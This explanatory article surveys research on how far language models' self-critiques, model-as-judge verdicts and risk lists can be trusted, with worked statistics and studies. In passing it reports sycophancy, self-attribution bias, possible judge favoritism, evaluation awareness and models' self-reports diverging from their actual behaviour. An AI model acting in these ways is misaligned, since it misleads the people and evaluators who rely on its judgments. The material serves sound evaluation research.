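# Reliability of language model self-critique and self-generated risk assessments

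## What is asked of a model when it critiques a plan or lists risks

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it to the words so far, until the answer is complete. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to draft letters and write code, and also to make judgments. An engineer pastes in a design and asks what could go wrong with it, a ministry asks for the main risks of a new technology, and many users ask the model how far they can trust it. The replies often read like the work of a competent consultant, but whether they are right depends partly on how developers build the model, since they do not write its answers about risk by hand.

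### How training shapes the answers

A model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that a base model may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text.

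Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first continues the training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can come from people who pick the better of two answers, usually through a second model that learns to predict their picks. For mathematics and code, they can come from an automatic check of the result. Some laboratories have a model compare the answers using a written set of principles.

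Developers' own accounts fit this outline. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on abilities and safety tests released with the model, lists internet text, private datasets and text from other models as training material. Post-training then steered the model toward the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between answers.

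The source of the score matters for critiques and risk lists because a program can test whether code runs but not whether a risk listed for a new tram line is real. A rater comparing two such lists has only minutes and probably no inside knowledge of tramways. Training on such ratings can therefore favor lists that look thorough over lists that are correct. It can also favor agreement with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy.

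Raters are even less able to judge a model's statements about itself. Šekrst traced one such statement, the stock disclaimer that begins "As an AI language model", through the training text of two small open model families. The phrase never occurred in the older family's pre-training text. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the newer family's pre-training text and 2,664 times per billion in the curated dialogues. About 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue made the phrase a default, which four trillion tokens of pre-training had not done. Raters then chose among finished sentences without seeing the model's internal state, so their choices could not correct a false self-description.

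A prompt could also easily override the resulting policy. The finished model claimed to be conscious in 8 percent of its answers to direct questions, but the figure was 76 percent on an item with an instruction to set its guidelines aside. The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the point about the raters does not depend on model size.

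### Its own output, somebody else's plan, itself

Suppose a parent asks a model for a week of meals for a child with a nut allergy, then asks it to check the menu for mistakes. The second request is for self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in an output that it, or another copy of it, produced. If the parent then pastes in the school's plan for a day at the coast and asks what the school has overlooked, the model is judging someone else's plan. Asking whether the model is good enough with allergies to rely on at all is a request for self-assessment, a judgment about the model's own abilities, behavior or dangers.

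The evidence needed to answer these three requests is in different places, though the requests look alike in a chat window. Nearly everything the model needs to check the menu is on the page. Satay sauce contains peanuts, and the child cannot eat them. The risks of the school trip depend partly on facts the plan may leave out, such as the tide times or whether the teacher with first-aid training is coming. The last question is about the model's record over thousands of other conversations, none of which it can see. A good answer about the menu is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer about the trip is reliable, and even weaker evidence that its answer about itself is.

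The objects of critique can overlap. When a developer asks its model to review the safety plan for that same model, the model is assessing both someone else's plan and itself.

### Producing, judging, explaining, repairing

A request to "look this over" can also mean several tasks. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) defined these tasks separately in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and trained models on all of them together. One of their examples, which shows the division well, uses a short story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve".

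| Task | In the example |
|---|---|
| Produce an answer | Asked for the story's setting: a medieval kingdom |
| Judge it right or wrong | The answer has a flaw |
| Say what is wrong | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Repair it | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

A model that can repair a plan may still fail to identify what is wrong with it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition proofs that human experts had already graded. One faulty proof left its analysis of cases incomplete. The open model GPT-OSS-120B supplied the missing justification itself and so wrongly passed the proof as correct. A model can make the same error with a plan if it silently assumes a missing step instead of reporting the gap. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this habit by telling the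 model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

*ScreenProof* (2026), which tested whether models can spot faults in screen designs, also found that performance differed between related tasks. Leading models answered 28 to 31 of 31 general design questions correctly. When a red box marked the defect, they named it in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. On unmarked pages, models of the same class still reported faults in 18 to 62 percent of real screenshots that had none.

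Finding where an error lies in a long piece of work is a task in itself, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates it from detecting and correcting the error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in long runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. Six leading models then tried to find the same step. The best succeeded in 26.8 percent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Telling whether a run had failed at all was easier, though every model leaned toward either false alarms or missed failures. The human annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake lay, so vague labels probably don't explain the low scores. The task also seems to be within models' abilities, since a much smaller model trained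 on the human labels did better than all six.

It is less clear how well a model can fix a fault once someone has found it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that models of that time mostly failed to find logical mistakes but could correct them once told the location. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) relies on that older result and still treats location as the bottleneck. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a reason for caution. A second attempt with a diagnosis of the error rescued 18.5 percent of 1,068 failed answers, against 15.1 percent without one. At most about 16 percent of the failures had any correct steps before the first error. In the rest there was nothing to preserve, so the model had to solve the whole problem again after just failing at it. That model was weak, with an average accuracy of 27.8 percent,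 so the results are little guide to how the best systems perform. But the explanation would apply to plans too, because a plan that rests on a false premise from the start has to be replaced, while a smaller error such as a wrong date is easy to fix once someone points it out.

### Where the practice came from

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were trying to solve a problem with training on human ratings, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. As tasks get harder, raters miss faults, and a model may learn to write wrong answers that look good to them. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Critique seemed promising because checking an alleged fault is often easier than finding one. For example, once someone points to a bug in a program, another person can look at that part of the code.

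In their main experiment, paid labelers listed every fault they could find in summaries of written passages. Labelers who saw eight critiques from a model found about 50 percent more faults than those who worked alone. To check whether labelers were simply accepting bad suggestions, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labelers with help caught the intended flaw 45 percent of the time, and those without help 27 percent. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so help from the model lowered the quality of critiques only slightly.

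The setting was modest for such a large hope, since people can evaluate summaries of short texts without help, as the team acknowledged. Some of the additional faults were nitpicks, and the model's critiques were clearly less helpful than those people wrote.

The same researchers also compared two ways of selecting the better of two answers written by a model. One used the model's bare verdict on each answer, and the other used how serious a fault the model could point out to a human judge. For summaries, selecting by verdict gave better answers, and larger models did not close the gap. The written critiques left out some of what informed the verdicts. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, selecting by critique worked better. Still, a short list of objections from a model does not establish that the model would rate the plan as sound.

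Six months later, researchers at Anthropic replaced human labels of harm with a model's judgments (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). They began with a model that would help with nearly anything. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. When prompted to identify what was harmful in its reply, it answered that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it advised against the idea. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of some 183,000 prompts, using one of 16 written principles each time, and trained a fresh model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under the same kind of principle, and its choices served as the harm labels. People still labeled answers for helpfulness.

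The motive was again supervision, since a short list of principles and a model to apply them might replace tens of thousands of human labels. Crowd workers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. But when Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", although the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the revisions. The researchers kept it mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

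A poor critique can still be useful in training, because the goal there is a better model. But an official who reads a critique of a flood-defense plan relies on the critique itself, so its individual claims have to be true.

### The same answer and the right answer

A common way to check a model's judgment is to ask it the same question again. This tests reliability, which is whether the model gives the same answer each time, but repetition alone cannot show that the answer is valid, or correct.

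Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models judge which of two answers was better, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. Both also favored answers based on their position. Qwen chose one position about 69 percent of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Several newer and larger models showed almost no position bias, so it is avoidable.

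Position effects are easy to check, but other failures of validity are harder to see. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small changes to texts and recorded whether seven model judges changed their verdicts. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader, but not when it had become firmer. In a project plan, such a judge might miss a change from "the contractor expects to finish by June" to "the contractor guarantees to finish by June".

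Accuracy and consistency can also vary separately from one model to the next. Naik and colleagues measured both on their proofs, counting a model as consistent when it gave the same verdict three times. Smaller open models came within about 10 percent of the leading ones in accuracy but were up to 25 percent less consistent. Asking such a model again is useful because a changed verdict is a warning. An unchanged verdict is less informative, and a differently worded prompt may still reverse it. The strictest of three grading prompts cut the accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3 percent, largely because it made models more likely to reject correct proofs.

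Good prose makes all this harder to notice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes model judges as having high face validity, meaning that their output looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. Consistent answers add to that impression, including when models describe themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behavior were stable under repeated measurement, yet the correlation between their direct self-reports and their actual behavior was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. Detecting this mismatch required a record of the models' behavior, since asking them again would not have revealed it.

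## How a critique or a risk list is tested against independent evidence

Researchers score a critique, a risk list or a self-assessment against ground truth. This can be an answer, a fault list or an outcome, such as a record of what a model did. Researchers obtain ground truth in several ways, and each leaves something out. Most of the scores are simple ratios.

### Four counts and the scores built on them

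In a hypothetical test, two critics each read the same 100 school evacuation plans and accept or reject each one. Half of the plans would work, and the other half contain one fault each.

| | Careless critic | Careful critic |
|---|---|---|
| Working plans accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Working plans rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty plans accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Faulty plans rejected | 10 | 45 |

Recall is the share of real faults that a critic finds. If every rejection of a faulty plan names the right fault, the careless critic's recall is 20 percent (10 of 50) and the careful critic's is 90 percent. Precision is the share of a critic's alarms that are real. It is 67 percent for the careless critic (10 of 15) and 90 percent for the careful one (45 of 50). A false acceptance is a faulty plan that the critic passes as correct. The careless critic passed 80 percent of the faulty plans and the careful one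 passed 10 percent.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. Suppose both critics assign a 90 percent probability of success to every plan they accept. The careful critic accepted 50 plans, of which 45 work, so its stated probability is accurate. The careless critic accepted 85 plans, of which only 45, or about 53 percent, work, so it is overconfident.

Someone who relies on a critic usually wants that last figure, the share of accepted plans that are correct. Let p be the share of correct plans in the batch, t the rate at which the critic accepts correct plans and f the rate at which it accepts faulty ones. Correct and accepted plans then make up pt of the batch, and faulty but accepted plans make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted plans that are correct is therefore

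pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.8, the probability that an approved plan is good is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 percent. The official started at 50 percent, so has learned almost nothing from the critic's approval. With f = 0.1, the probability is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90 percent. Both critics accept nine in ten good plans, so a test that used only good plans could not distinguish them.

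The share of approvals that are right also depends heavily on p, the share of plans that are correct. If only one plan in ten is correct, only half of even the careful critic's approvals are right. If nine in ten are correct, 91 percent of the careless critic's approvals are right, although it catches only a fifth of the faulty plans. A vendor's statement that most approved plans turned out well is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the plans submitted were good.

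### Checking programs and planted faults

The most reliable ground truth comes from an external verifier, a checker whose result does not depend on the model's own assessment. For example, a plan validator is a program that checks that each action in a plan is possible when it is taken and that the last one reaches the goal. In planning experiments, this lets researchers measure t and f directly. But a validator checks only the rules it was given. If it has no rule on drivers' working hours, it will pass a delivery schedule that exceeds the legal limit.

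*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit for security flaws. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, a company that sells a rule-based scanner for program code, and they used the scanner's 44 findings in ten small programs as the reference. Five configurations of Claude models each searched every program five times. In one program, all 25 runs reported a flaw in a database command that the scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think the flaw is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw in code that printed a database query without running it, which the scanner had correctly left out. Both reports count as mismatches with the scanner's list, and a person had to read the code to tell them apart. Tal and colleagues therefore describe their scores as agreement with the scanner, not as accuracy.

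When no program can check the work, researchers can plant errors in a sound document and see how many a reviewer finds. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with research papers from eight fields, adding errors such as flipped signs, false claims and gaps in proofs. The best reviewing system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 percent of the errors, and six models together found 83.3 percent.

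These figures measure recall, but the design does not measure precision. When a critic objects to an unaltered passage, the objection may be a false alarm or may point to a real mistake in the original paper, and it takes an expert in the field to tell which.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In this benchmark, one model (Gemini 3 Flash) wrote the errors, another (Claude Sonnet 4.6) filtered them, and Gemini then judged whether a critique described the planted error. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the planted errors may be the sort that models notice easily, which would make the recall figures too high. The team checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid. This suggests that most of them are real errors, but it doesn't show whether they are the ones an expert would worry about. Results also depend on which model writes the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713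 planted errors in scientific papers, models did worse on errors written by GPT-5 than on those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of flaws also matters. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted between one and nine flaws in each file of code. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, found 94 percent of the flaws when there was one per file and 46 percent when there were nine. Nearly all the flaws it reported were real, however many the file contained. A test with a single flaw per document would not have revealed the drop in the share it found.

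### Expert lists and the trouble with matching

No validator can check a list of risks for a new tram line, and there is no correct original in which to plant errors. In such cases, researchers usually compare the model's list with one from experts, so a real risk that the experts forgot counts against the model if it lists it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) asked a model which hazards could lead to which losses and used a handbook of hazard analysis as the answer key. One hazard in the handbook was the needless exposure of a bystander to radiation, and one loss was physical injury to a patient or bystander. The handbook did not link the two, so a model that made this obvious connection would have lost a point.

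An expert list can leave out many valid points. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had experts and four models appraise 24 papers on a virus that may contribute to breast cancer. The researchers checked 75 of each model's long answers by hand. In 67 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something the experts mentioned, but in 62 it added something that the appraised paper supported and the experts did not mention. A scoring rule that treated the experts' answers as complete would have marked all those additions as errors.

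Experts also disagree with each other, and the usual ways of reporting this can mislead. In the same study, at least two of the three experts chose the same answer to 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34. One reason both figures can be true is that people often agree by chance. If three people guess at random among three options, at least two of them will choose the same one 78 percent of the time.

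On open questions, such as what limits a paper's value as evidence, the experts tended to give different but compatible answers, while the models mostly repeated one another's answers. A poor match with one expert may therefore mean only that the model's answer covers a different part of the problem, so it makes sense to combine several experts' answers before scoring.

Another option is to add the model to the expert panel and see whether agreement falls. In this study, adding GPT-5 did not lower agreement, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro did, as it judged papers more favorably than the experts. A correlation alone can miss this kind of difference. For example, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models' ratings of security risks broadly followed those of senior professionals but were consistently lower.

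Having experts judge the model's items is quicker than having them write their own list. *LITMUS* (2026) used expert judgments to test a tool that writes risk summaries, asking experts about 50 records, for example whether a risk fitted the system's stated use. This method checks only what the tool wrote, so it cannot identify risks the tool missed.

Nobody can observe the true number of flaws in a research paper, so *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) pools every flaw that any human or model reviewer raised, merges the duplicates and has a model check each one against the paper. Each reviewer's recall is its share of the pooled list. This improves on using human reviews as the answer key, because a valid point earns credit even if only one reviewer made it. However, a flaw that every reviewer missed is not in the pool, so it lowers nobody's score.

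All these comparisons depend on deciding when two differently worded entries count as the same. If an expert writes that night staff may start to ignore alarms and the model writes "alert fatigue", most people would call that a match. "Loss of patient records" and "ransomware attack" are harder to judge, because a ransomware attack can cause the loss of records but doesn't always. The model's measured recall is higher when the matching rule is looser.

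Published studies use very different rules for deciding when a critique matches the evidence. Tal and colleagues counted a match whenever the type of flaw agreed, even if the model pointed to the wrong file. Nguyen and colleagues required the critique to quote the damaged passage, then had a model rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation fitted, and accepted a 3. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared risks named by developers, risks named by researchers and harms reported in the news by sorting them all into shared categories. This method can show which kinds of risk each source emphasizes, but it is too coarse for scoring a single list, because two entries under "privacy" may describe unrelated dangers. At a minimum, the people doing the matching should not know which list came from the model, and researchers should report how much their scores change under a stricter rule.

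### Risks that nobody listed

Pooling lists cannot reveal items that every list missed, but the overlap between the lists can be used to estimate how many there are. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in the next catch are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

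Suppose a project has N risks. An expert lists a of them, a model lists b, and m appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, a risk on the expert's list is as likely as any other to be on the model's, so the model should list about the same share of the expert's risks as of all risks. This means m/a is roughly b/N, so N is roughly ab/m.

Suppose the expert lists 20 risks and the model lists 15, with 10 in common. The model found half of the expert's risks, so its 15 are probably about half of all the risks, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 25 different risks, so an estimated five are on neither.

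If a second run of the same model replaces the expert, and each run lists 15 risks with 14 in common, the estimate is 15 × 15 / 14, or about 16. The two runs together also list 16 different risks, so the estimate would suggest that nothing is missing even if the project had 30 risks and the runs had missed nearly half of them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the runs are not independent. They share the same weights and training text, so a risk missing from one run is likely to be missing from the other. Suppose the model readily produces 16 of the 30 risks and never produces the other 14. Both runs then draw on the same 16, so the formula gives an estimate close to 16, which is the number of risks the model tends to name. If the two lists were identical, the estimate would equal their length, however many risks there were.

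In Tal and colleagues' data, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of the scanner's 44 findings in all five runs. An estimate based on the matches from any two runs would therefore be exactly 25.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known. He replayed the recorded actions of AI agents while outages made two activity logs lose records at the same time, and a separate ledger counted every action. The estimate from the two logs came with a range meant to contain the true count 95 percent of the time. The range contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of record, the final state of the system, which misses actions that were later undone but does not depend on the outages. With this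 comparison, the range contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs he had to set aside are counted as failures.

A risk list could be tested against something like accident reports or a log of complaints. A second model from another company may help less than one would hope, because models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

People are not necessarily independent either. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this happens with workplace deaths in Norway. If the police and the labor inspectorate know of a death, the doctor who fills in the death certificate has probably heard that it was work-related. The registers then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. Two experts from the same agency could easily bias a risk estimate in the same way, and no one could tell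 from their two lists. In document inspections, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. The 30 in the example above is therefore a rough figure at best.

The estimate could also be too high, because false entries inflate it. If the five risks that only the model named are false, b drops to 10 and the total from 30 to 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the general rule that, against a complete and correct list, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the other list's precision. Matching errors matter about as much. If the analyst misses two matching pairs, m falls from 10 to 8 and the estimate rises to 37.5. If the analyst wrongly matches two pairs,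 the estimate falls to 25. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of ranges containing the true count from about 95 to 40 percent, with no warning sign in the output. Risks have no identifiers, so this problem can't be fully eliminated.

### Swapped names, observed behavior and outcomes

Researchers can test a model's judgment without a list of known faults by presenting the same plan in two ways and comparing the ratings. They can describe the plan once as the model's own work and once as a colleague's, or have the request come once from someone who is proud of the plan and once from someone who doubts it. Because the plan is identical, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the framing. The first comparison exposes self-attribution bias (rating an action as safer or better when the model believes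 it took the action itself), and the second exposes sycophancy. Because these tests don't measure how good the plan is, they can't show which rating was right, and a model that is equally wrong under both framings passes.

A model's self-assessment can be tested against its behavior. Researchers ask the model how it would act in a situation, put it in that situation many times, and compare its answer with what it does. Blandfort and Pawar made a comparison of this kind. The result holds only for the situations the researchers thought to stage. The model may also behave differently than it does in ordinary use if it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

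Risk forecasts can be checked against what later happens. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the risks it puts at 10 percent will happen. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single event cannot refute a 10 percent estimate. A model can also be well calibrated but useless if it gives every risk the same average probability. A common remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so a forecaster does best by separating likely events from unlikely ones.

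Risk lists are hard to test against independent evidence. A warning that leads someone to repair a bridge may prevent the collapse, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. New dangers also have no record yet. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with a large collection of recorded incidents. Agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20 (0 means chance agreement) and a margin of error that included zero. Two threats that worried the experts had almost no public incidents, which the analysis attributes to their being new. Another risk had far more incidents than its rank suggested, partly because its definition was so broad. Incident records are still valuable because the events in them don't come from a model, but scoring a list of emerging risks against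 last year's incidents would penalize the most forward-looking entries.

### Models that grade models

Most of these designs require reading a great deal of text, and researchers increasingly give that job to a model. Nguyen and colleagues used one to match critiques to errors, and Loc and colleagues used one to verify flaws. This is reasonable if somebody has compared the model's grading with evidence that doesn't come from a model. Two systems for safety work show the difference between grading that has been checked this way and grading that has not.

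*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. The tool takes a plan for hazardous work, searches about 65,000 safety documents for similar incidents and writes a report on what could go wrong, using GPT-4o for much of the reasoning. To evaluate the reports, the team gave 20 of them to GPT-4 along with the work plans. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 gave the reports an average of 5.0 for accuracy and 3.0 for completeness.

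The average score of 5.0 is weak evidence that retrieving real incidents prevents unsupported claims, though Das and colleagues take it as confirmation. GPT-4 had no list of the hazards that safety staff at the site would have named, and a closely related model had helped write the reports. The average also means that practically every report received the top mark. Perhaps they all deserved it, or perhaps GPT-4 would have given full marks to a report with an invented hazard in it. The team could have tested this by planting a few invented hazards. The 3.0 for completeness is hard to interpret because, without a count of the hazards, nobody can tell whether the reports covered half of them or nearly all. The team had people grade the search results for five work plans but left expert evaluation of the reports to future work.

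Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared a model's ratings with clinicians' ratings in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One model plays the user, a chatbot replies, and a third model rates the conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user toward human help. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 of these conversations with the same scoring guide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and they were not told which chatbot they were reading. The clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with their majority verdict at 0.81.

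GPT-4o seems to have applied the guide about as consistently as another clinician would have. When Bentley and colleagues counted it as one more rater in the group, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. Its agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict does not make it a better judge than they are, because a majority verdict evens out individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than a single colleague.

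The clinicians' ratings also made it possible to find the judges' weak points. The four judge models agreed with themselves at 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs, so repetition alone would have made them look considerably better than they were. They caught 77 to 85 percent of the ratings that a majority of clinicians placed in the most harmful category, so f in the formula above was 15 to 23 percent for the cases that matter most.

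GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 when the chatbot was also GPT-4o, and 0.71 when it was Gemini 3. This gap may reflect favoritism, or GPT-4o's conversations may have been easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about them. Telling these explanations apart would require having GPT-4o rate identical replies labeled with different model names.

The clinicians' ratings have limits as ground truth. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the study. In their most common disagreement, one rater saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. The users were also simulated, and the clinicians' impression of how openly a user spoke about suicidal thoughts matched the intended level in only 36.5 percent of ratings. Testing whether a chatbot that scores well on VERA-MH keeps real people safer would require a record of what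 happened to those people.

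## Self-critique of answers that can be checked

Self-critique is easiest to study on tasks where an external verifier can check the answers, such as arithmetic puzzles and simple planning problems. Models did so poorly in the first careful tests, in 2023, that some researchers concluded they could not correct their own reasoning. Later results show that they can, under fairly specific conditions.

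### Why checking should help

The case for self-critique begins with the fact that, for many problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Suppose a phone company must assign one of four frequencies to each of 30 radio masts so that no two neighboring masts share one. There are more than a billion billion possible assignments, but an engineer can check a finished one by looking at each pair of neighbors once. Mathematicians call this problem graph coloring. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also find answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between finding and checking is the work of searching. It is still unknown whether some clever method can always avoid that search, which is the P versus NP question.

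The argument also assumes that a model can check answers it cannot reliably produce, and that it can use the faults it finds to write a better answer. If both assumptions hold, several rounds of critique and revision should raise accuracy. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* traces the underlying hypothesis, that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them, to Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques.

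Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. A model that checks the date of a treaty without looking it up can rely only on the memory that produced the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found checking was no easier than answering on a set of factual questions, but it doesn't accept that this is true of facts in general. It also cites work on tasks where models are better at producing answers than at checking them.

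Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that the argument applies to models. An algorithm needs fewer steps to check a graph coloring than to find one, but a model that answers by recalling something similar from its training text runs neither algorithm. How hard the problem is for an algorithm would then not predict how well the model checks answers.

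The premise about repair has a catch too, because a second pass can also spoil right answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the second pass is

a + (1 − a)r − ad

so critique helps only if (1 − a)r is larger than ad. A model that is right half the time gains whenever it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has to repair them at more than 19 times the rate.

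### The early failures

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school math problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and the request for a review probably pushed the model toward one of them. Rewording the request did not produce a gain for either of the two other models the team tried.

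Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of loop. Huang and colleagues found that two of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. The model therefore never reviewed right answers, so d was zero. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems rose to 97.5 percent. Stechly and colleagues note that such a loop hardly needs a critique on multiple-choice questions, because a model told that its choice was wrong can pick another.

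Critique should also be compared with other uses of the same computing time. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of the math problems with a single answer. Three copies that criticized one another's work reached 83.0 percent after producing a total of nine answers. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks on a table. GPT-4 wrote a plan and, under a separate prompt, judged it. This repeated until GPT-4 approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. Of 100 problems, GPT-4 solved 40 with a single plan and 55 with self-critique. With a plan validator as the critic instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

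The self-critique loop produced 100 final plans. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 correct ones and 38 of the 45 faulty ones. In the formula for accepted plans, p is therefore 0.55, t is 0.98 and f is 0.84. About 59 percent of the approved plans (54 of 92) were correct, compared with 55 percent of all the plans.

The loop helps explain why f was so high. It ended at the first approval, so most of the faulty plans that GPT-4 rejected never became final plans and were not counted. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrongly approved only 64 of 345 faulty Blocksworld plans, or 19 percent. But a critic with that error rate gives little protection if the loop continues until it approves something. If a problem is so hard that every draft is faulty, and each draft has an independent 19 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 15 drafts passes is about 95 percent.

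Stechly and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four tasks with 100 problems each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but swaps the names of actions and properties for unrelated words. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | One answer | Self-critique | External verifier, right/wrong only | External verifier, first error named | 15 fresh tries, external verifier picks |
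|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy in three of the four tasks, while an external verifier raised it in all four. Graph colorings are easy to check, but GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, often citing connections that did not exist. It discarded correct answers and was left with worse ones when it ran out of rounds. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong.

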